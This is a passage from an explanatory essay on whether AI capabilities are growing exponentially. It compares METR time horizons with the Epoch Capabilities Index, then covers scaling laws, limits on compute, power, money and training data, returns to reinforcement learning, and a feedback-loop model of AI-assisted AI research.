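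The paper later appeared as a position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still places the inflection point in the past, and now calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The new title may be literally true, but for a different reason from the one in the paper. On METR's new tasks, the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period, and growth is faster than exponential if its doubling time keeps shortening.

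None of this rules out a bend after July 2026. METR says its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its chart could not show growth slowing above that level. Detecting such a slowdown would require longer tasks or a different measure.

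## How the choice of measure shapes the curve

A different measure can also change the shape of the curve. The table below shows one invented course of progress on four scales: an ability score, two invented benchmarks and a time horizon. The ability score uses the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The score starts at GPT-4's level and rises by 0.55 points a year, the average pace the paper reports among leading models. The time horizon comes from a conversion formula in the same paper.

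| Years elapsed | Ability score | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 50% | 0.1% | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 2.15 | 90% | 1% | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 98.8% | 10% | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 99.9% | 50% | 28 hours |
| 4 | 3.80 | almost 100% | 90% | 210 hours |

Progress appears to almost stop after the second year on the easy benchmark. On the hard benchmark, scores barely change for two years and then rise sharply. The horizon in hours curves steeply upward, while the ability score rises in a straight line throughout.

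### Percentage scores and their ceiling

A benchmark has saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that their results barely differ. Most AI benchmarks reach this stage within years or even months of their introduction, according to Ho and colleagues. A flat line near 100% is not evidence of a plateau in ability, because rapid progress would produce the same line. Very hard tests hide progress among weaker models. GPT-2 was much more capable than its predecessor, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

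An exponential curve can't fit a percentage for long. In early 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, drew exponential curves through the scores on four benchmarks. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post written in reply, points out that one of these curves doubled every 237 days and had reached 87% by March. It would pass 100% in late April, and by summer it would have AI beating human experts an impossible 110% of the time.

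The post is right that such scores have to follow something more like an S-curve. But the ceiling comes from the way the test is scored, so the S-curve isn't a sign that AI itself will improve more slowly, as the post claims. The post also cites the latest gain on the same benchmark as evidence of slowing, because at 12 percentage points it was smaller than the previous gains. But that gain, from 71% to 83%, removed two fifths of the remaining failures.

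Odds are more informative than percentages when scores are close to 100%. In the table, the odds of success on the easy benchmark multiply by nine every year, even after the score has almost stopped rising. In practice, the usefulness of odds is limited because some benchmarks contain faulty questions that keep even a perfect model below 100%.

A real plateau would show up on tests where models still score well below the maximum. If the leading models stopped improving at around 50% on several hard benchmarks, the maximum score could not be the reason.

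### How Epoch builds its index

The ECI gets around the ceiling by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. The method resembles item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α controls how quickly scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

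The researchers chose the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They could then compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores linked the benchmarks.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. The researchers fixed the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on their scale and about 150 on the published ECI, which uses different units.

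The best models' ability scores rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 points a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Release dates play no part in the fit, so the method did not force the scores to rise steadily over time. But the straightness does depend on the formula. Suppose we replace each ability C with A = e^C and each difficulty D with B = e^D. The formula becomes

score = A^α / (A^α + B^α),

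which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. Measured by A, however, ability grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.7 a year. No benchmark result could favour one version over the other, because their predictions are identical.

### How METR builds the time horizon

METR's formula has almost the same form. For each AI model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human task time:

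probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)).

The task time t is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. Here log₂ h replaces Epoch's ability C, and log₂ t replaces its difficulty D. Epoch estimates difficulty from how well AI models do, while METR estimates it by timing people.

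A steady rise in ability therefore becomes exponential growth in hours, because if log₂ h rises by the same amount every year, h multiplies by the same factor. The same conversion works for an ordinary test score. METR's original tasks took people between one second and 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, a model's horizon would double each time it solved another 6% of them.

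METR's exponential trend also depends on two facts that could have been otherwise, so some critics go too far when they conclude that the method guarantees it. Tasks got steadily harder for AI models as the logarithm of human time rose, and the models' ability rose steadily with release date. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates.

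In other fields, the time a task takes people sometimes poorly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. METR left a benchmark out of its main comparison across domains if, for more than half of the models, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's own tasks, the average factor was about 1.8. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks.

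The ECI and the time horizon mostly show the same progress on different scales. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula for converting one into the other, using about 60% of the models in METR's data and keeping the rest to test it:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. By this formula, a gain of 0.55 points a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months.

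Nguyen and Fithian found an even closer match when they re-analyzed METR's data and let difficulty rise unevenly with human time. After rescaling, their estimates of each model's ability matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996. Their own corrected horizons matched less closely. METR's chart is therefore close to an ability index with hours marked on the axis, and those marks are accurate only where difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time.

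Nobody knows how much harder tasks become for AI as they lengthen beyond 30 hours, where METR's tasks end. If week-long tasks are only slightly harder than day-long ones, a steady rise in ability would make the time horizon grow faster than exponentially. If they are much harder, the horizon would grow more slowly even though the models were improving at the same rate as before.

### Small gains in reliability

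Another route from small gains to exponential ones starts with the steps that make up a task. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is p^n. Setting this to one half gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln p,

which is approximately 0.69/(1 − p) when p is close to 1. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task that the model has an even chance of finishing.

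| Reliability per step | Gain in percentage points | Steps completed with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 6,931 |

A chart of reliability would look flat after the second row, while the number of steps grows tenfold from each row to the next.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. As reliability rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, the gains shrink, but the number of steps doubles each time, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They argue that if the economic value of AI depends on how long a task it can finish, further spending on computing power may be worthwhile even when gains on short tests are small.

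Another test measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one go while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If each model was equally reliable at every step, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right and Claude about 99.95%, so the two would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps.

The formula assumes that reliability stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues' experiments show that the first assumption can fail badly. They asked smaller models to add one number per turn without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than an even chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had about an even chance of reaching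 the sixty-ninth.

To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were just as vulnerable. The errors did not affect models trained to reason before answering, so constant reliability is a better approximation for them. But the task was artificial, and the model received the whole plan in advance. In real tasks, models can go wrong in more ways, but they often have a chance to notice and fix their mistakes.

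### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

The same idea gives a simple model of METR's results, in which an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains why he proposed this model and why he no longer believes it. Its formula is

probability of success = 2^(−t/h).

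The 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 25% for a two-hour task and 6% for a four-hour task.

Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, suggests that the time a task takes a human is a proxy for the number of distinct subtasks it involves, and that the failure rate is roughly the share of subtasks the agent can't do. If so, exponential growth in the horizon means that this share is shrinking exponentially.

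The model is simpler than METR's formula because it describes each agent with one number instead of two, and Ord says it fits the data reasonably well. But it predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found it to be only a sixth to a quarter as long.

Ord changed his mind because of a re-analysis by Gus Hamilton, who allowed the failure rate to change in the course of a task:

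probability of success = e^(−(t/λ)^k).

The number λ sets the length of task an agent can manage. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. As AI models improved, λ rose but k hardly changed.

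A falling failure rate does not prove that an agent becomes more reliable as it works, because the analysis compares success on tasks of different lengths, not when agents failed within a task. If each task had a constant failure rate, but some tasks had higher rates than others, agents would succeed at long tasks mainly when those tasks had low rates. The average failure rate would then seem to fall with length. The constant-rate model could therefore still describe individual tasks, even though it is wrong about the average.

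The risk of failure compounds over a task in either case. Halving a constant failure rate doubles the horizon, while with k at 0.6, halving the failure rate at every point in the task would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 3.2.

The choice of formula greatly changes the estimated horizon at high success rates. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, with METR's slightly ahead, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Much useful work needs that level of reliability, but Ord concludes that the data are not enough to determine the length of task that agents can complete 99% of the time.

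### Is any vertical axis the right one?

If the same set of models can produce both a straight line and an exponential, then "exponential" and "incremental" partly describe the choice of measure. On this view, no single measure is the correct one for the vertical axis. A student who scores 80% in an exam isn't twice as good at the subject as one who scores 40%, and a doubled benchmark score likewise doesn't mean that an AI model is twice as capable.

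Measuring progress by the hours added to the time horizon leads to strange conclusions. METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor, Opus 4.6. In hours, this one update was a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it accounted for a little over one of the more than a dozen doublings since GPT-2.

The human time for a task also depends on whom METR times. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. The staff already knew the code, so the gap does not mean they were 5 to 18 times as able. Timing the staff instead would shorten the measured length of these tasks by two to four doublings, but the doubling time would not change if the factor were the same for tasks of every length.

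The opposing view is that hours, unlike index points, mean something outside the test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's score of about 2.6 isn't very informative on its own, and they suggest converting scores into time horizons to make them easier to interpret. Sinha and colleagues point out that employers often pay people for their time, so a task that takes a person a week has a rough price. There is no similar way to price a gain of ten ECI points.

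This is a good reason to use hours when asking which tasks AI can do, but a weaker reason to use them when measuring how much AI has improved. An employer can use the price of a 16-hour task to estimate what AI might save on it, but a model with a 16-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable, or twice as useful, as one with an 8-hour horizon. The index also covers many benchmarks for which nobody has timed people, while METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields.

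Whether AI ability grows exponentially depends on the unit used to measure it, so neither side can settle the question without first choosing one. A narrower question, such as when AI could take over a job that now takes someone a week, already implies a unit, which in this case is the time a person needs to do the job.

### What a change of scale preserves

Some conclusions hold on any scale. Stretching or compressing an axis doesn't change the order of the models on it or the date on which a model passes a threshold. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a one-hour horizon corresponds to an ability score of 2.35, so leading models would pass both on the same day. A complete stop in progress is also visible on every scale, except where a test has saturated and would look flat even if progress continued.

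Whether a trend speeds up or slows down depends on the measure. The same trend can speed up when measured in hours, rise steadily in index points and slow down as a percentage. Doubling times also depend on the scale, and "twice as capable" has no meaning unless the scale is specified.

A sudden change of pace survives a smooth rescaling of the axis, because the rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same number. If progress abruptly becomes twice as fast on one scale, it does so on the other. A gradual bend, by contrast, can disappear. But an uneven scale can create a jump. Tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a small gain in ability carries a model across most of that range, and its horizon appears to jump.

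Unlike rescaling, switching to tests that cover different skills can change the order of the models. Claude models, for example, did better than expected from their overall ability on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images.

The choice of axis affects any forecast made by extending a straight line, because a trend that is straight on a logarithmic axis is curved on an ordinary one. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an ability score of 2.65. If scores keep rising by 0.55 points a year, they would reach 3.74, equivalent to a horizon of one working month, around August 2027. Plotting the same trend in hours on a logarithmic axis gives the same date. But if we convert GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores to minutes and extend a straight line through them on an ordinary axis, the horizon wouldn't reach one working month until after 2150.

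Models released between the two show that the straight line in ability points is more plausible than the line in minutes. For December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the line in minutes gives a horizon of about 130 minutes, and the line in ability points gives about 60. The horizon implied by o1's actual score is 46 minutes.

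## The inputs behind AI progress and their diminishing returns

The best models' ability scores have risen in a roughly straight line, while the computing power used to train them has multiplied every year. Returns to compute diminish steeply, so each equal step in ability takes several times as much compute as the one before. Progress has looked steady because developers have kept multiplying the compute they use.

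### The arithmetic of a scaling law

In its simplest form, a scaling law for training compute is

error = E + A × C^(−a).

C is the compute, and researchers estimate A and a from training runs. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The rest is the reducible error. With an illustrative exponent a of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

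If compute grows by a factor of g every year, the reducible error is multiplied by g^(−a) each year. It therefore falls by a constant percentage, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly cut in reducible error | Years to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 8% | 9 |
| 3× | 5% | 13 |
| 1.5× | 2% | 34 |
| none | 0% | never |

Progress can slow even while compute keeps growing. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the logarithm of the error would fall only a quarter as fast.

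The true exponent is uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found about 0.05, but it fitted the whole error without separating out E. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) does separate out E, and its fit implies an exponent of about 0.15, at which ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 30%. The four-to-one ratio between fivefold and 1.5-fold growth is the same for any exponent, because it equals ln 5 / ln 1.5.

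A small fall in prediction error can also bring a large gain in what a model can do, so these percentages don't measure usefulness. Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, is nevertheless pessimistic because of the arithmetic. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's summary of his essays, he expects progress to stall fairly soon unless the next models speed up AI research or developers find something new to scale. Whether he is right depends on how long each input can keep growing.

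### Training compute, chips and power

Estimates of growth in training compute differ somewhat. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, cites work by Whitfill and colleagues that found growth of three to four times a year. Epoch AI has put the figure for leading models closer to five times a year.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) is the most detailed published estimate of the physical limits. It concludes that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, will probably be feasible by 2030. Reaching that scale requires training compute to grow about fourfold a year. With an exponent of 0.05, the 10,000-fold increase would cut the reducible error by 37%.

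**Chips.** Sevilla and colleagues estimated that manufacturers could supply a single training run in 2030 with the equivalent of about 100 million Nvidia H100 chips (range 20 million to 400 million). They expected the main bottlenecks to be fast memory and the capacity to package it with processors. Better chips help too, but as TSMC's figures show, each new manufacturing process now brings a smaller gain than it did under Dennard scaling.

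**Power.** They expected electricity to be the tightest limit. By 2030, a single site might get 1 to 5 gigawatts, while a training run spread over several sites might get 2 to 45. Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026), a Portuguese-language account of Stanford's AI Index, reports that AI data centres have a combined capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, enough to supply New York State at peak demand. Much of that capacity is used to serve users rather than train models.

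If this total doubled every year, after four years it would pass 470 gigawatts, close to the average electricity use of the United States. Growth at that pace would have to slow around 2030 even without public opposition. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

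Sevilla and colleagues' estimate is now two years old. It covers what suppliers could build if somebody paid for it, and they did not predict that anybody would.

### Money

Suppose training compute grows fourfold every year and chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year. Spending then has to grow by a factor of 4/1.4, or about 2.9, every year. Starting from $1 billion today, the cost of a training run would reach about $190 billion in five years and $1.6 trillion in seven.

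*METR Time Horizons* puts the limit at about the same time, because scaling past 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If budgets then stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved. This is why the row for 1.5-fold growth is worth taking seriously.

How soon investors will stop depends on what they earn. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, finds that AI companies' revenue is rising at historically fast rates, while compute costs and infrastructure spending are reaching record levels. Fast-growing revenue can support larger budgets for a while, but it has to come from customers, and the sums required would soon be large even compared with national economies.

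Funding is the input most likely to fall suddenly, because investors can change their minds within a quarter. Power stations take years to build, so delays in the power supply are visible in advance.

### Training text

Larger models need more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers get the lowest error for a given amount of compute when they increase parameters and text in equal proportion. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so the text required grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fourfold in a year, the text has to double.

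*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Alibaba reported training its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. If that amount doubled every year, it would reach 288 trillion, almost the whole stock, around 2028. It would reach the low estimate by 2027 and the high one around 2030.

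Villalobos and colleagues themselves put this date between 2026 and 2032. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* reports that the AI Index cites the same range, and suggests that apparently exponential growth in capability may be approaching a structural ceiling.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shows what kind of ceiling this would be. It splits the reducible error in two:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

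where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants. If D stops growing, a developer can still reduce the middle term by building larger models, but the last term no longer shrinks. Returns to further compute would diminish faster than a simple power law predicts, and the error would level off above E.

That ceiling applies only to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and only if developers can't replace human writing. They can reuse the same text several times, add images and video, or have models generate new text, though nobody has established how far generated text can substitute for human writing. Running out of text would be a good reason to expect slower gains from pre-training, but it wouldn't be enough by itself to predict a plateau in AI.

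### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

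Researchers multiply this factor by the growth in actual compute to get "effective compute". With fourfold growth in actual compute, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* uses a similar figure, tenfold a year. It notes that time horizons and AI companies' revenue have lately grown at about that rate, and calls the match suspicious but possibly coincidental.

Algorithmic gains have no known physical limit and no accepted end date. This suggests that AI progress would continue, more slowly, even if compute stopped growing. But algorithmic gains depend partly on compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token,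 makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

In that example, most of the gain appears only because training runs have grown 100,000-fold. A forecaster who credits the full factor of four to algorithms will overestimate progress once compute stops growing. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, and small tests can miss methods that work only at large scale.

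Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow only modestly in between. He is guessing, since the companies' methods are unpublished, and he asks them to release the data that would settle the question. He is concerned with AI that improves its own algorithms, but the same data would show how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly.

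### Reinforcement learning from a small base

Since 2024, developers have added much more reinforcement learning after pre-training to produce reasoning models. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding exercises, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. He says it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute, which is the compute a model uses while answering.

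His evidence comes from charts OpenAI published for its own reasoning models. In the essay version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he uses o1's slope on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, to estimate that raising the score from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning for o1 and a further tenfold increase for o3.

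Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16, so each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning doubled the odds. The second chart gives almost the same figure. Each doubling of the odds therefore took ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before.

Progress can be fast even with returns this poor, as long as the amount of reinforcement learning starts very small. The table shows a hypothetical case in which total training compute grows fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows twentyfold a year until it makes up half.

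| Year | Total training compute | Reinforcement learning | Share of total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 20× |
| 2 | 1,600 | 400 | 25% | 20× |
| 3 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 50% | 8× |
| 4 | 25,600 | 12,800 | 50% | 4× |

A third year of twentyfold growth would require 8,000 units, more than the developer's entire budget of 6,400. From the fourth year on, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain, the gain in the fourth year is less than half of that in the first, even though total compute is growing as fast as before and the method works as well.

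*METR Time Horizons* uses this catch-up argument to explain why time horizons began to grow faster in 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute, and that the doubling time will return from about 3.5 months to seven. The models would keep their gains from the faster period. Two years at that pace would make horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise be, which is equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate.

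Ord himself sees slightly more room for growth. In February 2026, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that reinforcement learning compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and then perhaps tenfold again, since OpenAI had already used ten times as much pre-training compute for GPT-4.5. By his own rule, that hundredfold increase has about the same effect as a tenfold increase in inference compute. He expected at most a modest slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

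Another limit is the supply of suitable problems. Ord points out that reinforcement learning improves only those capabilities for which training can reward a verifiable result. Its gains may therefore slow at different times in different fields, and in some fields it may never help much.

The evidence for the catch-up argument is suggestive but limited. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw the predicted pattern in METR's 80% horizons, which barely rose after GPT-4, rose quickly until o3, and then returned to roughly the earlier slope. Another reader replied that the 50% horizons showed no such clear slowdown. With so few models after o3, the difference could easily be noise. AI companies don't publish what share of their compute goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders can only guess how close that share is to its limit.

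The argument also gives some support to people who expect fast progress. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the speed-up came without faster growth in compute costs. If developers could find one method that achieved so much with a small share of their compute, they might find another, though, as with jet engines and heat-assisted disks, it is hard to predict when.

### Compute at answering time

A model can also do better by reasoning for longer before it answers, or by making several attempts. This input can grow very quickly, because a developer only has to run the model more. But users pay for the extra reasoning on every task, whereas training costs are spread over all of a model's users. A hundredfold increase in reasoning would raise the cost of a $1 task to $100 for each user.

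Ord concludes that most future gains from reinforcement learning will require longer reasoning, which will raise deployment costs by orders of magnitude. No one has published an estimate of when these costs will limit progress, and there may be no single date, because the limit depends on what each answer is worth. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that an answer costing $100,000 would still be a bargain if it solved an open research problem that a $100 answer could not.

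Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, and that Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning rests on thin data. The second criticism is fair because, as far as Ord knew, OpenAI had published the relevant training curves for only one benchmark, a school mathematics competition, which may be a poor guide to other work.

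The first criticism contradicts Ord less than it seems to. Ord describes the cost of advancing the frontier, and Epoch AI describes the cost of a fixed capability behind it. If the cost of a fixed capability fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $100 today would cost $1 in two years, and most users would hardly notice the delay. Each new capability would still cost $100 when it first appeared. Ord's cost is the relevant one for predicting when AI will first do month-long tasks, but Epoch AI's matters more for predicting when firms will use it widely.

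Extra reasoning can also hide a slowdown. Ord said in the discussion thread that METR's time horizons might keep rising partly because developers spend more on inference, and that a benchmark that ignores costs may not show that they are exploding. Time horizons could then keep following a straight line while the price of each new point on it rose steeply.

### The case for an early limit and the case for 2030

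Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. A 12-member panel chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge published the third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. In the first takeaway listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. But the panel thinks scaling is now running into data and compute constraints, which are moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute.

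Constantin says progress is constrained because new, high-quality data is scarce and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It also finds that AI's economic effects don't yet show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

Sevilla and colleagues concluded that compute can grow about fourfold a year until 2030. Much of their apparent disagreement with the panel comes from addressing a different question. Sevilla and colleagues asked whether suppliers could provide the chips and electricity, while the panel also considered whether the results justify the price.

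The disagreement over data is partly about timing. A shortage in 2026 is at the earliest end of Villalobos and colleagues' range. Developers may also run short of high-quality text well before they exhaust the total stock, so the panel could be right about high-quality text even if the total lasts until 2028 or later.

Ord's argument challenges the panel's expectation that longer reasoning will replace scaling as the main source of progress. Longer reasoning uses more compute per answer, so it moves the cost from training to daily use without removing it. Smaller models and better algorithms could offset some of that cost, which is essentially Epoch AI's reply to Ord.

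The panel doesn't predict a plateau. Its last takeaway, also in Smith's list, is that the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five if the current pace is sustained. The estimates best fit a slowdown that could start in 2027, when reinforcement learning may have caught up, and that becomes hard to avoid soon after 2030, when further growth in compute would strain electricity supplies and budgets. The later date is firmer because it rests on measurable physical quantities and costs, whereas the earlier one depends on how AI companies divide their compute, which they keep secret.

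### How much a slowdown would delay longer tasks

METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, which means it grows 3.3 times a year, close to Whitfill and colleagues' figure of three to four times for compute. If horizons grow in proportion to compute, and compute grew 1.5 times a year, horizons would also grow roughly 1.5 times a year, doubling about every 20 months. Going from a 16-hour horizon to one working month takes 3.4 doublings.

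| Pace | Doubling time | Time from 16 hours to one working month |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pace since 2024 continues | 3.5 months | 1 year |
| Return to the pace of 2019–2025 | 7 months | 2 years |
| Compute grows 1.5-fold a year | about 20 months | almost 6 years |

The end of the reinforcement-learning catch-up would delay AI's ability to complete month-long tasks by about a year, and a severe slowdown in compute growth would delay it by almost five years.

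*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, uses OpenAI's projections of its own compute. It estimates that models would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% success seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

Their model assumes that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, for example by paying for experiments, so a compute slowdown reduces both sources of growth. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems could do enough of the research to offset the slowdown. They inferred the proportional relationship from the steady growth of both compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025.

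As with Moore's law and Wright's law, such data cannot show what one quantity will do once the other slows. The relationship also fits the most recent data poorly, because horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024 and the growth of compute has not sped up to match. The seven-year delay remains plausible if that speed-up was a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, but it is too long if developers can keep finding methods that need only a small share of their compute.

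## Whether AI doing AI research can offset diminishing returns

If growth in compute slows, AI systems might make up for it by doing some of the research. Better models add research effort, which yields better algorithms and, in turn, better models. But each improvement takes more effort than the last, as it did with chips. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

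In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when the feedback loop from AI doing AI research would keep progress accelerating even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) point out, in a METR note with the same title, that some people use the term for any feedback from AI models to their successors and others only for fully autonomous research.

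### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

The condition multiplies three numbers, one for each link in the loop:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return 1. At that return, a developer needs three times the effort to keep algorithms improving at the same pace once they are three times as efficient.

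One estimate from Epoch AI's data is that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3) to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The feedback loop between AI capability and AI research then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

That last figure is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a true fourfold gain would be only 9% per point. The product of the three numbers, or the strength of the loop, would be

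1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 = 0.56.

Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient and no outside input grows. Models then gain 7 points, which raises research effort 1.9-fold. Keeping up the pace would take a threefold rise, so progress slows. If the same fourfold gain in productivity had come with only 8 points instead of 16, the strength would be 1.13. Effort would then rise 3.4-fold, more than the threefold rise needed, and progress would get faster with every round.

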